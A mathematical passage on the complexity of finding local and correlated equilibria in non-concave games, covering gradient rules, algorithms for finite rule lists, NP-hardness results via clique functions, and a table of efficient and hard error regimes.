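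Ahunbay (2024), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, takes a function h of the whole strategy profile and defines each player's rule as a short move along the gradient of h in their own variables. If all players run gradient ascent with the same step size η, each round changes h by about η times the players' total first-order gain from these rules. Over many rounds these changes add up to the difference between the last and first values of h, which is bounded, so the average gain tends to zero. The boundary needs extra care, which Ahunbay provides for a class of strategy sets that includes the box and the simplex. Because h may depend on everyone's strategies, the result covers coordinated changes that proximal rules do not. But it covers only first-order gains, so it does not bound gains from curvature.

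### Finitely many rules

If Φ is a finite list of rules, an efficient algorithm exists for every ε > 0, however small ε is compared with δ². The rules do not have to be local or even continuous.

In each round, the algorithm of Cai and colleagues assigns probabilities to the rules, with more weight on those that would have earned more so far. Starting from an arbitrary strategy, the player repeatedly draws a rule from these probabilities and applies it to the latest strategy, forming a chain of about √T strategies. The player then plays one of them at random. Applying one more random rule turns each strategy into the next one, so the average gain depends only on the two ends of the chain and is at most about 1/√T for payoffs between 0 and 1. The regret is bounded because the weighting also ensures that no single rule does much better over time than the random mixture.

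In earlier work by Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi, the player had to find a distribution that the random rule leaves exactly unchanged, a fixed-point problem with no known efficient solution. The random chain avoids this problem.

The number of rounds is at most 64(log|Φ| + log(n/β))/ε², where n is the number of players and β the permitted probability of failure. With two players, 1,000 rules each, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 7.8 million. But the time per round grows in proportion to |Φ|, because the player has to evaluate every rule. With one rule for each possible clique in a graph, the number of rounds would still be polynomial, though each round would take exponential time.

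Cai and colleagues also consider all convex combinations of a finite list of δ-local rules φ, which move x to a weighted average of the points φ(x). Their algorithm replaces each payoff with a linear one and then uses a similar chain. It works for errors above Lδ², twice the threshold for shifts and interpolations.

### One player and all local rules

A single player has nobody to correlate with, and an algorithm's output is a list of points with probabilities. If Φ contains all δ-local rules, one of them makes the best available move at every point. The expected gain from this rule is the probability-weighted average of the best gains at the listed points. If that average is at most ε, the best gain is at most ε at some listed point, which is therefore an (ε, δ)-local maximiser.

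The list therefore provides the same information as a local maximiser. When k < ω, the key lemma on the clique functions f_k says that every point of size at most δ/2 has a move that gains more than δ²/(8d²). If at least half the probability lies on such points, a single rule that applies these moves and keeps the other points fixed has an expected gain of more than δ²/(16d²). An ε-approximate equilibrium with ε ≤ δ²/(16d²) must therefore put less than half its probability on points of size at most δ/2. When k ≥ ω + 1, the same reasoning shows that it puts less than half on points of size at least δ/2. The distributions for k = 1, …, d therefore determine ω up to an error of one, and finding ω to that accuracy is NP-hard, as before.

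The norm-maximisation instances that show local maximisation is hard for ε up to Lδ²/2 also work here. We can run the earlier test on every point of the list. If no point gives a long vector in the polytope, then every vector in the polytope is short, because one of the points is a local maximiser. So for every fixed c > 0, finding a distribution that is stable against all δ-local rules is NP-hard at ε = (1 − c)Lδ²/2.

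### Do smaller sets of rules help?

The rule in the argument with f_k treats every point separately, but small errors can be hard to achieve even against a very restricted set of simpler rules. Cai and colleagues show that, on the box, finding an equilibrium against the interpolations and one additional rule, which shrinks a point towards the origin by a fixed small amount, is NP-hard for ε ≤ δ²/(576d⁸) if 1/δ is polynomial in d.

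The average size of the points on the list is enough to prove a result of this kind. Take f_k with k = r − ½ on the polytope x ≥ 0, Σxᵢ ≤ 1, whose diameter is √2, and let λ = δ/√2.

If the graph has a clique of r vertices, let x* divide the weight equally over a largest clique, so that f_k(x*) > 1/(2d²). Moving a fraction λ towards x* from a point of size s gains at least λ²/(2d²) − 4λs. For this to be at most ε on average, the average size must be at least

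λ/(8d²) − ε/(4λ).

If there is no such clique, f_k(x) ≤ −s²/(2d²) everywhere. Consider the rule that moves every point a distance a straight towards the origin, or all the way if it is closer than that. It gains at least as/(2d²) at the farther points and never loses. The closer points have size at most a√d, so the average size is at most

a√d + 2d²ε/a.

With a = λ/(32d^2.5) and ε = δ²/(2048d^6.5), the average is above 0.12λ/d² if the clique exists and below 0.1λ/d² if it does not. Both rules are proximal, so the problem for the 2025 family is NP-hard when ε is a small enough multiple of δ²/d^6.5. Gradient ascent solves it when ε = Lδ²/2.

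The calculation also shows that allowing convex combinations of a finite list of rules can make an equilibrium hard to find. Moving a fraction λ towards x* is a weighted average of moving that fraction towards each of the polytope's d + 1 corners. Adding the shrinking rule gives d + 2 rules. An equilibrium against these d + 2 rules is easy to find for every ε, but an equilibrium against all their convex combinations is NP-hard to find at order δ²/d^6.5. The reason is the same as for the triangle, where raising any one or two coordinates lowers f_k but raising all three together increases it.

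Without the shrinking rule, the interpolations can still shrink points, but only by a fixed fraction. The gain from this is λs²/(2d²), which is tiny for small points. If the graph has no clique, the average size is then at most √(2d²ε/λ). This bound is small enough to distinguish graphs with a clique from those without only when ε ≤ δ³/(600d⁶). For interpolations alone, the complexity seems to remain open for errors between order δ³ and order δ².

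| Rules | Efficient for | NP-hard for |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | every ε > 0 | – |
| Convex combinations of a finite list of δ-local rules | ε > Lδ² | ε ≤ δ²/(2048d^6.5), for some lists |
| Interpolations | ε > Lδ²/2 | ε ≤ δ³/(600d⁶) |
| Shifts | ε > Lδ²/2 | ε < 1, with δ = √d |
| All δ-local proximal rules | ε > Lδ²/2 | ε ≤ δ²/(2048d^6.5) |
| All δ-local rules, one player | ε > Lδ²/2 | ε = (1 − c)Lδ²/2, any fixed c > 0 |

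The hardness result for shifts covers only global moves, where δ equals √d, the diameter of the box. The proof reuses the function that equals 1 at the corners satisfying a logical formula and 0 at the others. If some corner satisfies the formula, a single shift sends every point of the box to that corner by adding 1 to the coordinates that should be 1 and subtracting 1 from the rest. An equilibrium with ε < 1 must then include a point where the function is positive, from which we can again read off a satisfying assignment. For interpolations with δ = √d, which include all constant rules, the problem is NP-hard for ε ≤ 1/24.

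For shifts with small δ, the complexity of achieving an error below order δ² seems to be open when players have many variables. When each player has few variables, a finite list of shifts is enough. Projection never increases distances, so shifts by two vectors a distance ρ apart lead to payoffs that differ by at most Gρ. For example, if a player has one variable, G = 1 and δ = 0.1, replacing all shifts with 2,001 evenly spaced ones adds an error of at most 0.00005. The algorithm for finite lists then works for any number of players. The list grows exponentially with the number of variables per player.

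With several players and all δ-local rules, even the first-order regime is unsettled. Suppose each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy, as in poker when we describe a strategy by the probabilities of its sequences of moves. As in bimatrix games, moving only a fraction δ/D of the way makes any rule δ-local and shrinks its gain by the same factor. An algorithm that achieved ε = δ² against all δ-local rules would therefore find a correlated equilibrium with error at most Dδ. According to the 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues, nobody knows how to compute correlated equilibria efficiently in general concave games. Learning with low regret against all rules would not be efficient, because it takes a number of rounds exponential in either the dimension or the inverse of the permitted regret, even for games played in turns.
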